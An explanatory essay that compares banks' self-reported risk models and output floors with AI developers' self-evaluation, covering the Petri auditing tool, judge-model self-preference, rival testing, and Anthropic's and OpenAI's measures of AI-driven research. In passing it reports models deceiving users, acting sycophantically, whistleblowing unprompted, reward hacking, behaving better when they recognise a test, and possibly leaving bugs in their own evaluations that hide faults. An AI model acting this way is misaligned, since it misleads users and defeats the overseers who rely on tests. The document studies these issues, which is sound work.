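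Plosser and Santos didn't compare the estimates with later defaults, so they can't say which banks were right. Some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period in which their estimates did not yet determine their required capital, although they already had reason to develop favourable methods. Banks can also disagree without being biased. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found wide differences among nine large American banks, but only a few gave consistently high or low estimates of default.

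### Trading risk

Banks also use internal models to set capital for their trading. They report value at risk, which, in the version regulators use, is the loss a bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Outsiders can check this figure much sooner than a loan estimate by counting the days on which losses exceed it. An accurate model should average about 0.63 such breaches per quarter of 63 trading days.

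Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted breaches at 16 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks' models overstated risk in calm years, with an average of 0.09 breaches a quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 0.15 after 2009, and understated it in the crisis, with an average of 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. The average over the whole period was 0.54, which makes the models look sound.

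Volatile markets would produce extra breaches even at an honest bank, so Begley and colleagues controlled for the quarter and for each bank's usual number of breaches. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. Greater risk-taking doesn't explain this, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher risk figure, and its losses should exceed that figure no more often than before.

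A bank's model might still have become less accurate just as its capital fell. Begley and colleagues tested this using the way regulators penalise breaches. A bank with up to four breaches in a year is in a "green" zone. A fifth moves it into a "yellow" zone, with closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. By then it has already borne much of the penalty, so it has less to lose from further breaches. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Their models may have been somewhat worse, but probably not by enough to explain so large a difference.

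The penalty for understating risk also comes late. A bank can hold less capital immediately and may not be penalized until several quarters later, or ever if markets stay calm. This is most attractive to a bank that is short of capital, and Begley and colleagues found that the link between low capital and breaches was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress. Better rules may not help, since Sizova found that after a change meant to capture American banks' market risk more fully, the banks reported less risk and understated it more often.

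### The case for internal models

Fixed weights are crude because they require too much capital for safe loans and too little for risky ones. Under the standard approach, a bank that lends €100 million to an unrated company must hold €8 million of capital, whatever the company's condition. The Committee's table implies €2.4 million for a borrower with a 0.1% chance of default and €15.4 million for one with a 10% chance, assuming accurate estimates and a 45% loss on default in both cases.

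Banks' internal models can also use information about borrowers that a regulator doesn't have, such as how good a company's managers are. In Germany, models that supervisors had approved were better than those still awaiting approval at identifying which borrowers were more likely to default, even though the approved models' estimates of default risk were too low overall. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues give access to private information as one reason banks' estimates for the same loan differ.

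The reform did move lending in the intended direction. German banks with internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies with low estimated risk, but those were the companies whose risk the banks understated most. Behn and colleagues don't judge whether the extra lending was worth the weaker protection. Plosser and Santos object to the argument from private information for a different reason. The argument assumes that banks will keep reporting what they know once the information costs them money.

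### Approval, reviews and floors

Regulators have always set conditions for letting banks use their own risk models to set capital. A German bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before supervisors would approve it for this purpose, and then had to validate it every year. The current rules from the Bank for International Settlements (2022), which hosts the Basel Committee, require a bank to show its supervisor that it meets the conditions at the start and continues to meet them.

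Approval did not prevent the German errors, and Behn and colleagues offer several reasons. Supervisors had hundreds of models to check and checked them one at a time, so they had few defaults by which to judge each one. They also couldn't see the interest rates. Most importantly, they approved the models before the banks had used them to set capital. Even a sound model will underestimate risk if staff leave out bad news that isn't in the borrower's accounts. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of approved models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. Behn and colleagues doubt that models built by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their behaviour to those models too.

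The Basel III reforms completed in December 2017 gave banks less discretion. They raised the minimum default probability a bank may use and set more detailed rules for how it makes its estimates. They also introduced an output floor, which limits how far a bank's internal models can reduce its capital requirement below the level set by the standard approach.

Suppose the floor is 75% of the standard requirement, a figure chosen for simple arithmetic, and the loan in the example is the bank's only one. The standard requirement is €8 million, so the floor is €6 million. The bank can no longer hold only €5.57 million, but it still holds less than the €7.39 million that the true risk requires. The floor limits the benefit of a low estimate without making the estimate more accurate. It also penalises honest banks with very safe loans. A bank that correctly calculates a requirement of €2.4 million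 would have to hold €6 million, and would again have a reason to prefer riskier borrowers.

### What an output floor would mean for AI developers

Applying this to AI is an inference from the banking rules. A developer's test results help determine which safeguards a model needs, under safety thresholds the developer set. Those safeguards cost money and can delay a release, much as capital is costly to a bank. An output floor would set minimum safeguards using a standard measure the developer doesn't control, so the developer's own tests couldn't reduce safeguards below that minimum.

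For instance, outside evaluators could run a fixed set of tests on every advanced model and assign it to one of four levels of safeguards. If they put a model at level four, the developer could use its own more detailed tests to argue for level three but not for level two. The developer's knowledge of the model would still count, but a very reassuring result would help it no more than a moderately reassuring one. Regulators could also copy the minimum default probability by requiring developers to assume some minimum level of danger for any model above a certain size, however well it does in their tests.

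Choosing the standard measure would be the hard part. Bank regulators could use the fixed weights they already had, and they could express both methods' results in euros of capital. AI has no agreed unit for comparing a developer's test results with an outsider's or for measuring how much protection a safeguard adds. Model size is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to danger, since a small model can have a dangerous skill that a larger one lacks. Fixed tests are more informative, but developers could train their models to do well on them. A floor based on either measure would constrain a developer that exaggerates its model's safety, but the floor would be too low if the measure missed a danger.

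## Petri: an auditing tool built by Anthropic and used on its own and rivals' models

An output floor for AI would need a test that evaluators could run on every developer's models. Petri, a free auditing tool that Anthropic built and released in October 2025, makes such a test possible. It searches for worrying behaviour, such as deceiving a user or helping with a crime. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) explains that one AI model invents a situation and plays the people in it, the model under test responds, and a third model scores the transcript. Anthropic wrote the original test but competes with the other companies whose models take it, and its own models are often among those that do the scoring.

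Anthropic no longer maintains Petri. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 8 May 2026 that development had passed to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that others would see its results as neutral. The announcement doesn't say who funds Meridian. Petri's third version came out at the same time, and Meridian's release notes had reached version 3.0.9 that month.

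Anthropic said at the handover that it had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried a pre-release version of Petri on Sonnet 4.5, and later made the tool a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Petri runs on Inspect, a software framework from AISI.

### One run, and the choices in it

Each run begins with a seed instruction, a short plain-English description of what to test. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* uses the example of a user near the start of a manic episode who doesn't realise it. Following the seed, the auditor model plays this user to see whether the target, the model under test, will support irrational or destructive plans.

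The developer that builds the tool chooses which seeds to include. It knows which faults it has already fixed in its own models, so it could write many seeds about those and few about the rest. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends trying draft seeds on a few models, including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet that misbehave more readily. This could count against Claude, because the seeds that are kept are ones that made a Claude model misbehave. It could also favor newer Claude models, if Anthropic has since trained those faults out of them.

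The auditor then writes the target's instructions and the user's messages, and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. In the example, the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada. If the target urges caution, the auditor can rewind the conversation, leaving the target with no memory of the first attempt, and try a softer request, such as help with a spontaneous road trip.

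An auditor that gives up easily makes the target look safer, so the choice of auditor model and its instructions matter. Anthropic rewrote the instructions repeatedly because early auditors either gave up after one refusal or pressured the target into misbehaving. GPT-5 seemed better than the other auditors at testing Claude's Sonnet models, so leaving it out would probably have made them look safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less reliable because it confused its role with the target's in about 10% of transcripts.

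A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, and Anthropic warned in 2025 that this probably made some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores slight underestimates. Petri 2.0 added more realistic seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes produced a median 47.3% drop in how often Claude targets said they were being tested. Gemini 3 Pro voiced this suspicion much less often than recent Claude models did, so an artificial test may favour Claude without anyone intending it, though Anthropic published the evidence and worked to reduce the effect. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* makes testing more realistic still by running coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with their real instructions and tools.

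Finally, the judge model reads the transcript and scores each item on a list from 1 to 10, with written reasons. For the manic user, a typical result might be 6 for unprompted sycophancy (encouraging the user too readily) and 1 for awareness of the test. The first release had 36 items. The builder chooses and words the items and recommends a judge, and Anthropic had tuned its judging instructions for Claude Opus 4.1. One item, "misaligned behavior", covers anything that might be concerning, and Anthropic accepts that reasonable people will disagree about what belongs there. A company's models should do well if it trains them on the same idea of good conduct that it writes into the list.

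### Results across developers

For the first published comparison, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Two Claude models, two from OpenAI and one from Google took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the safest profile. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic called concerning.

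The January 2026 comparison used 181 seeds, two auditors, and three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, with similar results. OpenAI's GPT models were the least likely to take drastic, unrequested action, and Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Every model in both comparisons is now at least a generation old.

Anthropic's models ranked at or near the top both times, but so did those of its closest rival, and Anthropic reported a measure on which that rival won. It also published an unflattering experiment on whistleblowing, meaning a model's reporting of apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. The experiment planted suggestive remarks in the documents, such as a warning that a regulator must not find out. These remarks measurably affected only two of the models tested, both of them Claude models. None of this looks like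 an attempt to rig the results, but a comparison that relies on Anthropic's seeds can't show how Claude would do on seeds written by someone else.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), an outside benchmark that tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, also ranked Claude first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.66 out of 5, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4.65 and GPT-5.2 scored 4.53. The benchmark was not fully independent of Anthropic, because some scenarios came from Petri and from Bloom, another Anthropic tool, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge. Petrova and Burden had people review the machine-written scenarios, and they found a correlation of 0.84 between the judge's scores and human ratings on 50 of them. However, the judge and the human raters seldom identified the same faults, even when their scores were similar.

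### Whether judges favour their own family

A judge model that scores answers from its own family highly may be right. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate preference from quality. Models from four families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, judged pairs of answers written by other models from the same families. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more than it supported the other families' answers. The other judges also favored Qwen's answers, so the gap may partly reflect quality rather than bias.

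The better comparison is between different judges on the same answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, so the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 7.6 points. Yi's judge also favoured its own family by 7.6 points, though it looked unbiased on the first measure because Yi's answers were weak. Across the four families, the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

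Familiarity may explain much of this. Text from a judge's own family is easier for it to predict, and when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for that, their estimate of the preference fell by 61%. A judge could therefore favour its maker's models without any commercial motive. Hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested judges on medical answers.

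The models in *Who Judges Matters* are old, but newer commercial judges have shown the same tendency. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers after adjusting for human ratings of quality, while two older Claude models hardly did so. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used tasks with right answers, such as whether a program passes a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed programs as those of an unrelated model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 1.8 times as likely. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so the large ratio may rest on few mistakes. On medical conversations, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges. The paper also found more bias on criteria that penalise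 faults than on those that reward merits, and most of Petri's items look for faults.

Anthropic itself checked the AI models that serve as Petri's judges. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did, but its ratings of other developers' models were closer to theirs. Anthropic called this slight evidence that judges favor models from their own developer, and it reported no similar pattern for the Claude judges.

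Studies of safety judging have mostly found small effects:

- *AURA-Eval* (2026) replaced the judge from the tested model's own developer with one from DeepSeek. The share of behaviour rated safe fell by between 0.4 and 2.0 percentage points for the four models. None of these changes was statistically detectable, though all went in the direction that family preference predicts. Only one of the three judges changed each time, which would have diluted any bias.
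- *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) normally leaves out a model's judgement of itself. Including it would have changed 6 of 318 verdicts and no rankings.
- In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe and GPT-4o rated 18% safe. The two agreed exactly on Claude Opus 4.5. This check covered only 150 responses.

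*aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of how safely chatbots handle psychological problems, reports a larger effect. The Gemini judge scored its own family's replies 0.99 points above the average of the GPT-5 and Claude judges. The GPT-5 and Claude judges scored their own families' replies about 0.12 points below the average of the other judges, which *aipsy-judge* interprets as mild self-criticism.

However, the judges also differed in general strictness. Gemini gave an average score of 4.56, GPT-5 4.05 and Claude 3.67. If those averages cover the same replies, the Gemini judge scored about 0.70 points higher than the others overall, which leaves roughly 0.3 points of favouritism towards its own family. By the same arithmetic, the Claude judge favoured its own family by about 0.5 points, because it scored about 0.64 points lower than the others overall but only 0.12 points lower on Claude. It could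 therefore give Claude an advantage in a ranking even though it scored Claude lower than the other judges did.

### How a judge or a scoring list can reorder two models

Suppose a neutral judge gives two models the scores below, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. The numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving users | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Helping with misuse | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Taking drastic action unasked | 2.6 | 1.5 |
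| Average of the first two items | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Average of all three items | 1.87 | 1.67 |

A ranks as safer than B when the list has only the first two items, but B ranks as safer when the third is added. The judge is honest in both cases, so whoever writes the list determines which one ranks as safer.

If the evaluator keeps all three items but uses a judge from A's family that scores A 0.3 points too low on each, A's average falls to 1.57 and A is ahead again. If the evaluator instead averages this judge's scores with those of two unbiased judges, A's average falls by only 0.1 points, to 1.77, and B stays ahead at 1.67. Two of the five judges in Anthropic's first comparison were Claude models, so a bias of 0.3 points in each would have lowered a Claude model's average by 0.12 points, enough to reverse a narrow lead.

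Narrow leads are common. Awuni and colleagues measured an average preference of 6.7 points, which was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a chatbot leaderboard. Switching judges can also change the order of the models even when neither judge favours its own family. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge put Gemini ahead of Claude by 0.60 to 0.59 on one measure, while a Gemini judge put Claude ahead by 0.68 to 0.67.

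Judge models agree more when they have reference answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) used judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to grade five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, on visual puzzles with reference answers, and all three judges ranked the models in the same order. Petri's judges have no reference answers for deception or sycophancy.

### Open code and shared blind spots

Anyone can read Petri's seeds, instructions and scoring list, change them, and run the tool with other models. If OpenAI suspected that the judging instructions favoured Claude, it could rewrite them and publish the scores from both versions. Anthropic calls its seeds and scoring items examples rather than recommendations, and some researchers write their own. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is an example, although its experiments used Claude Sonnet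 4.6 as both auditor and judge.

Using an auditor and judge from the same family as the target model does not always distort the result. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as auditor and judge for several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It compared those versions only with one another, so a general preference for OpenAI's models would have shifted all their scores in the same direction.

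Open code is a good defence against biased instructions, because critics can point to the biased line, but a weaker one against missing scenarios. In January 2026, Anthropic added 70 seeds covering topics such as collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duty and ethics. A critic reading the October version would have found no faulty line about collusion.

Even with the code public, Anthropic can also run Petri privately and choose which results to report. Its internal tools had a realism filter before the public version did. Anthropic could have avoided awkward topics and withheld bad results, but there is no evidence here that it did either. The handover to Meridian removes Anthropic's control over future versions but leaves in place the seeds that Anthropic wrote.

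Wide use of Petri can also lead evaluators to miss the same faults. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of a model's serious faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of the faults go undetected. If they use the same seeds and miss the same faults, 20% go undetected, and the second evaluation increases confidence without adding information. The more of its own seeds AISI writes, the more independent its sabotage tests are of Anthropic.

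Judges can share blind spots too. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that a judge may agree with a related model because their training overlapped, so their agreement isn't independent verification. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), adding a second check from the same Qwen family raised one judge's accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% on questions designed to exploit deference to authority. A check by GPT-4o did better on three of the four biases tested. Mixing judges from different developers therefore helps with scoring errors, but it doesn't make up for scenarios missing from the audit.

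### Testing by a rival, and by the model itself

A competitor has a reason to look for faults that a developer would rather not find. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI reported on tests of each other's models. Anthropic used automated auditing agents of the kind that became Petri, and says they brought out whistleblowing and reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is scored to get credit for it. It later said Petri's first 111 seeds could approximately recreate the results. Anthropic therefore tested a rival's models much as it tested its own, which made comparison easier but carried over any gaps in the scenarios.

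Rivals also have reasons to hold back. Each company was about to be the subject of the other's report, so publishing a harsh one risked receiving one in return. Neither gained much by publicising a fault that its own models shared. Both could benefit if the public and legislators concluded that the industry can check itself, and either could refuse to take part again. These are inferences from the companies' positions, and they don't show that either company softened a finding. They do suggest that testing by a rival works best for faults that only one company has, and that an evaluator that sells no models is better suited to testing for faults common to both.

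In some system cards, the reports published with their models, developers say that a model helped to build or debug its own evaluations. A model with a hidden fault might leave in place a bug that conceals it. A bug could also survive by accident, because a low score on a broken test of a dangerous skill looks reassuring and gives neither the model nor a hurried engineer much reason to investigate. How much this matters depends on the task. Anthropic's researchers had Claude Code, its coding agent, count words in the auditor's messages, and anyone can repeat a count. A model's decision that a test failed only because of a bug is harder to check, so someone else should review such decisions and rerun the original test. Anthropic also relies on its models' judgement when it rates how much of its research is led by AI.

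## Developers' own measures of AI progress: Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's research milestones

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. Anthropic used Claude to rate the work, and OpenAI announced that it had met its own target. Both sets of figures stem from concern about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human involvement. Neither company claims to have reached that point.

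Outsiders have few ways besides developers' own measures to track how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show this, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that such evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

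Forecasters still rely on developers' own measures of AI progress. In November 2026, the six people behind an AI Futures Project forecast put an estimate of Anthropic's pace into their model. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, all six now expect that in 2027 an AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding and match the research judgement of its best people. Three months earlier, each of them had given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance.

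Legislators may soon rely on developers' measures of AI progress too. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic bars its use in research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require a delay of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's policy also has a safety threshold for research speed, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

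### How Anthropic's index works

Anthropic calls its measure the R&D Automation Index. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff do these tasks and how much they involve AI, and a separate Claude judge assigned the levels of AI involvement, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

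The levels come from Epoch AI and run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that at AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. At AL3, an engineer whose training run breaks down might tell Claude which logs to read and then which repair to write. At AL4, the engineer would ask Claude to get the run working again and would then approve the result. At AL5, Claude would notice the fault and repair it unasked.

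Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026. Its share was 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. By August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. Globaia reports that they matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task matched exactly 35% of the time. Claude therefore looks at least as consistent as the staff, but people evidently find the scale hard to apply.

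Agreement within one level also offers limited reassurance about the 26%, because that figure depends on the line between two neighbouring levels. Suppose Claude actually led 20% of the work and collaborated on 70%. If the judge rated one in ten of the collaborations a level too high and made no other mistakes, it would report that Claude led 27%. Its ratings would still be exactly right for 93% of the work and within one level for all of it. The agreement figures don't show whether the judge's errors tend upward, which would inflate the share Claude led.

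A judge biased toward Claude probably could not have produced the whole rise, since it would have overrated Claude's role in February too. It could have produced some of the rise, because most of the work was at a lower level, "AI assists", in August 2025, and as more of it reached AL3, the judge could have misclassified more of it as AL4. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of standard methods, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

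The nearest outside comparison is Epoch AI's list of 62 tasks that researchers and engineers do at leading AI companies. Epoch rated writing code, generating training data and launching training runs as typically led by AI, but put choosing what to work on and deciding what to release at level 1. These ratings broadly match Anthropic's picture. However, Epoch calls them best guesses, and they describe the industry in general. No outsider has published a separate set of ratings for Anthropic's work.

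### From a share of the work to a speed

Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast research moves, which the index doesn't measure. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the rest would still take 74% of the original time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude's help with other tasks would increase the speedup, and the time people spend checking its work would reduce it. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

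Anthropic estimates speed by combining each model's benchmark scores into a single number, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and looking at how quickly that number rises. When it published the 26% figure in September, it had not found a sustained doubling. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

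METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then made its own estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Scores had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since, 1.9 times as fast. The other estimates differ mainly in what they include.

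| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, as thezvi reports it | at least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other developers' models added | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Adding other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR says 1.4 is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and catching up, but too low if other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast, and that the benchmarks favour tasks whose answers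 are easy to check.

Even if the pace had doubled, Anthropic may not have crossed its threshold, because something other than AI could have caused part of the increase. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. Since speedups multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, a figure AI Futures also uses. On METR's central estimates, AI alone had therefore not quite doubled the pace, although a doubling is well within the uncertainty.

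On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Outsiders still can't tell from either document what result would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise.

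### What outside reviewers found in the risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports arguing that its models are safe enough under its policy, and METR has reviewed several of them. In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work and found most of the evidence clearly represented (METR, 2026).

METR was more critical of the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative. This small mistake made the case for low risk look stronger than it was. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. It recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated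 R&D" section* takes account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, so the review seems to have had some effect.

METR could compare the public version of the August 2026 report with a private version and other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

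According to METR, Anthropic's results twice erred in the direction that favours a developer trying to avoid stricter safeguards. The miscounted answer is a plain error, but the public can't fully check METR's judgement about the August report because METR based it partly on private data. Neither finding establishes that Anthropic meant to mislead, and Anthropic gave METR the private report that made the comparison possible.

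Anthropic could also redact non-public information from METR's reports, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about acceleration. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered, because the same redaction protects the public from a faster race and Anthropic from its competitors.

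In September, Anthropic reported that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one sample week, or 12% of the computing used in research done by AI. It counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally, which lowered the reported safety share. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between the two. Globaia reports that Anthropic withdrew this part of the assessment before METR had reached any conclusions, so the published share has no outside check.

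### OpenAI's "research intern"

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that it met the goal, "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) observes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result.

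OpenAI doesn't specify how often the system must succeed to meet the definition, how much it may cost, or how much help a person may give. A system would arguably qualify whether it completed one in five such tasks or nearly all of them.

Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. For every eight-hour day of human work, the research organisation ran agents for the equivalent of 3.1 days. This counts running time, so an agent that works for eight hours and fails adds as much as one that succeeds. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

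OpenAI also measured how often agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, using an AI classifier to judge the outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but they exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier found uncertain. If 50 of 100 tasks succeeded, 20 failed and 30 were uncertain, for example, the reported success rate would be 50 out of 70, or 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. If agents fail more often on the uncertain tasks than on the others, excluding those tasks overstates the success rate.

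People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is compatible with the definition, which allows human direction, but these tasks are shorter than the "few days" it specifies, and OpenAI's discussion includes no corresponding figure for tasks of that length.

OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, warns that figures such as the amount of code are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and expects overall progress to be slower than the individual measures suggest. It also reports that agents do very little high-level planning. But no outsider has published a check of the claim about the intern. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes another study, for which METR gained access to OpenAI's most capable internal models in the spring of 2026. That study examined whether agents could run without human knowledge,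 not how far they speed up research.

### Incentives that pull both ways

A developer can gain from a high measure of progress. Anthropic published its index and gave METR access while preparing what could be the largest initial public offering ever, and investors may pay more for a company whose product improves itself. High numbers also support Amodei's call for a legal speed limit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI start-up Argil, objects that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and keep others out. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its milestone alongside a call by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

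A developer can also benefit from a low measure, which can keep it below a safety threshold and spare it stronger safeguards or a delay. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Low measures also attract less attention from regulators.

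Anthropic's record therefore doesn't support a simple prediction that developers will exaggerate their progress, or that they will understate it. Anthropic understated its acceleration in August, but it also published the 26% and declared the threshold met. It also had a far more impressive number available. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

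The evidence better fits a narrower prediction, that developers will report low numbers in documents that determine safeguards and high numbers in documents meant for investors and legislators. The two risk reports fit the first half, and the index and OpenAI's milestone could fit the second. But these are only a few documents, and there are other explanations. Research sped up during 2026, so a report written in the summer would tend to look too cautious by the autumn. Companies selling shares also list many risks because investors can sue over omissions, which may be why Anthropic announced the threshold in a filing.

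Outside measures also have errors. When METR (2026) studied how much AI helps software developers, it found that 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR concluded that its estimate of the benefit was probably too low.

### A dispute over unpublished research

The most direct allegation that a developer held back unfavourable findings concerns OpenAI's economic research. In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company that September, wrote to colleagues that the economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocate. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff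 that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that as a leading developer it also had to build solutions. A spokesperson called the team's work rigorous and said the company had widened its scope.

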